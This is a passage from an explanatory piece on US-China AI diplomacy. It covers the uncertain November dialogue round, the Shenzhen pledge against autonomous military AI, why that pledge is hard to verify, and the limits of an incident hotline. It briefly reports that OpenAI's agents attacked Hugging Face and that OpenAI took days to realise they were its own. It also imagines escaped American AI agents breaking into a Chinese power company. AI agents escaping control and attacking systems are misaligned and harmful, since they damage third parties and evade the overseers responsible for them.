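It is unclear whether the separate November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described it as due that month, and by 5 December neither government had announced that it had happened. The governments may consider the Shenzhen meeting sufficient, or they may have met without announcing it. Abiri complained that a channel for incidents works only after something has gone wrong, and he wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do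 before they release a powerful system.

The Shenzhen meeting produced one promise of restraint. Bessent said both leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This extends an understanding of November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the new pledge will work. Neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping it, either. A drone that waits for a human's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second overnight. An inspector would need access to the other side's command systems, which no military is likely to permit.

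The incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it does not verify anything either. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, a prompt message from Washington might prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 agreed to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing should get into the habit of talking before they need to. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call with the defence minister, Wei Fenghe.

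A government also cannot pass on information it does not have. OpenAI took days to realise that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own. If the victim had been in Shanghai, the US government would at first have had nothing to send through the channel.
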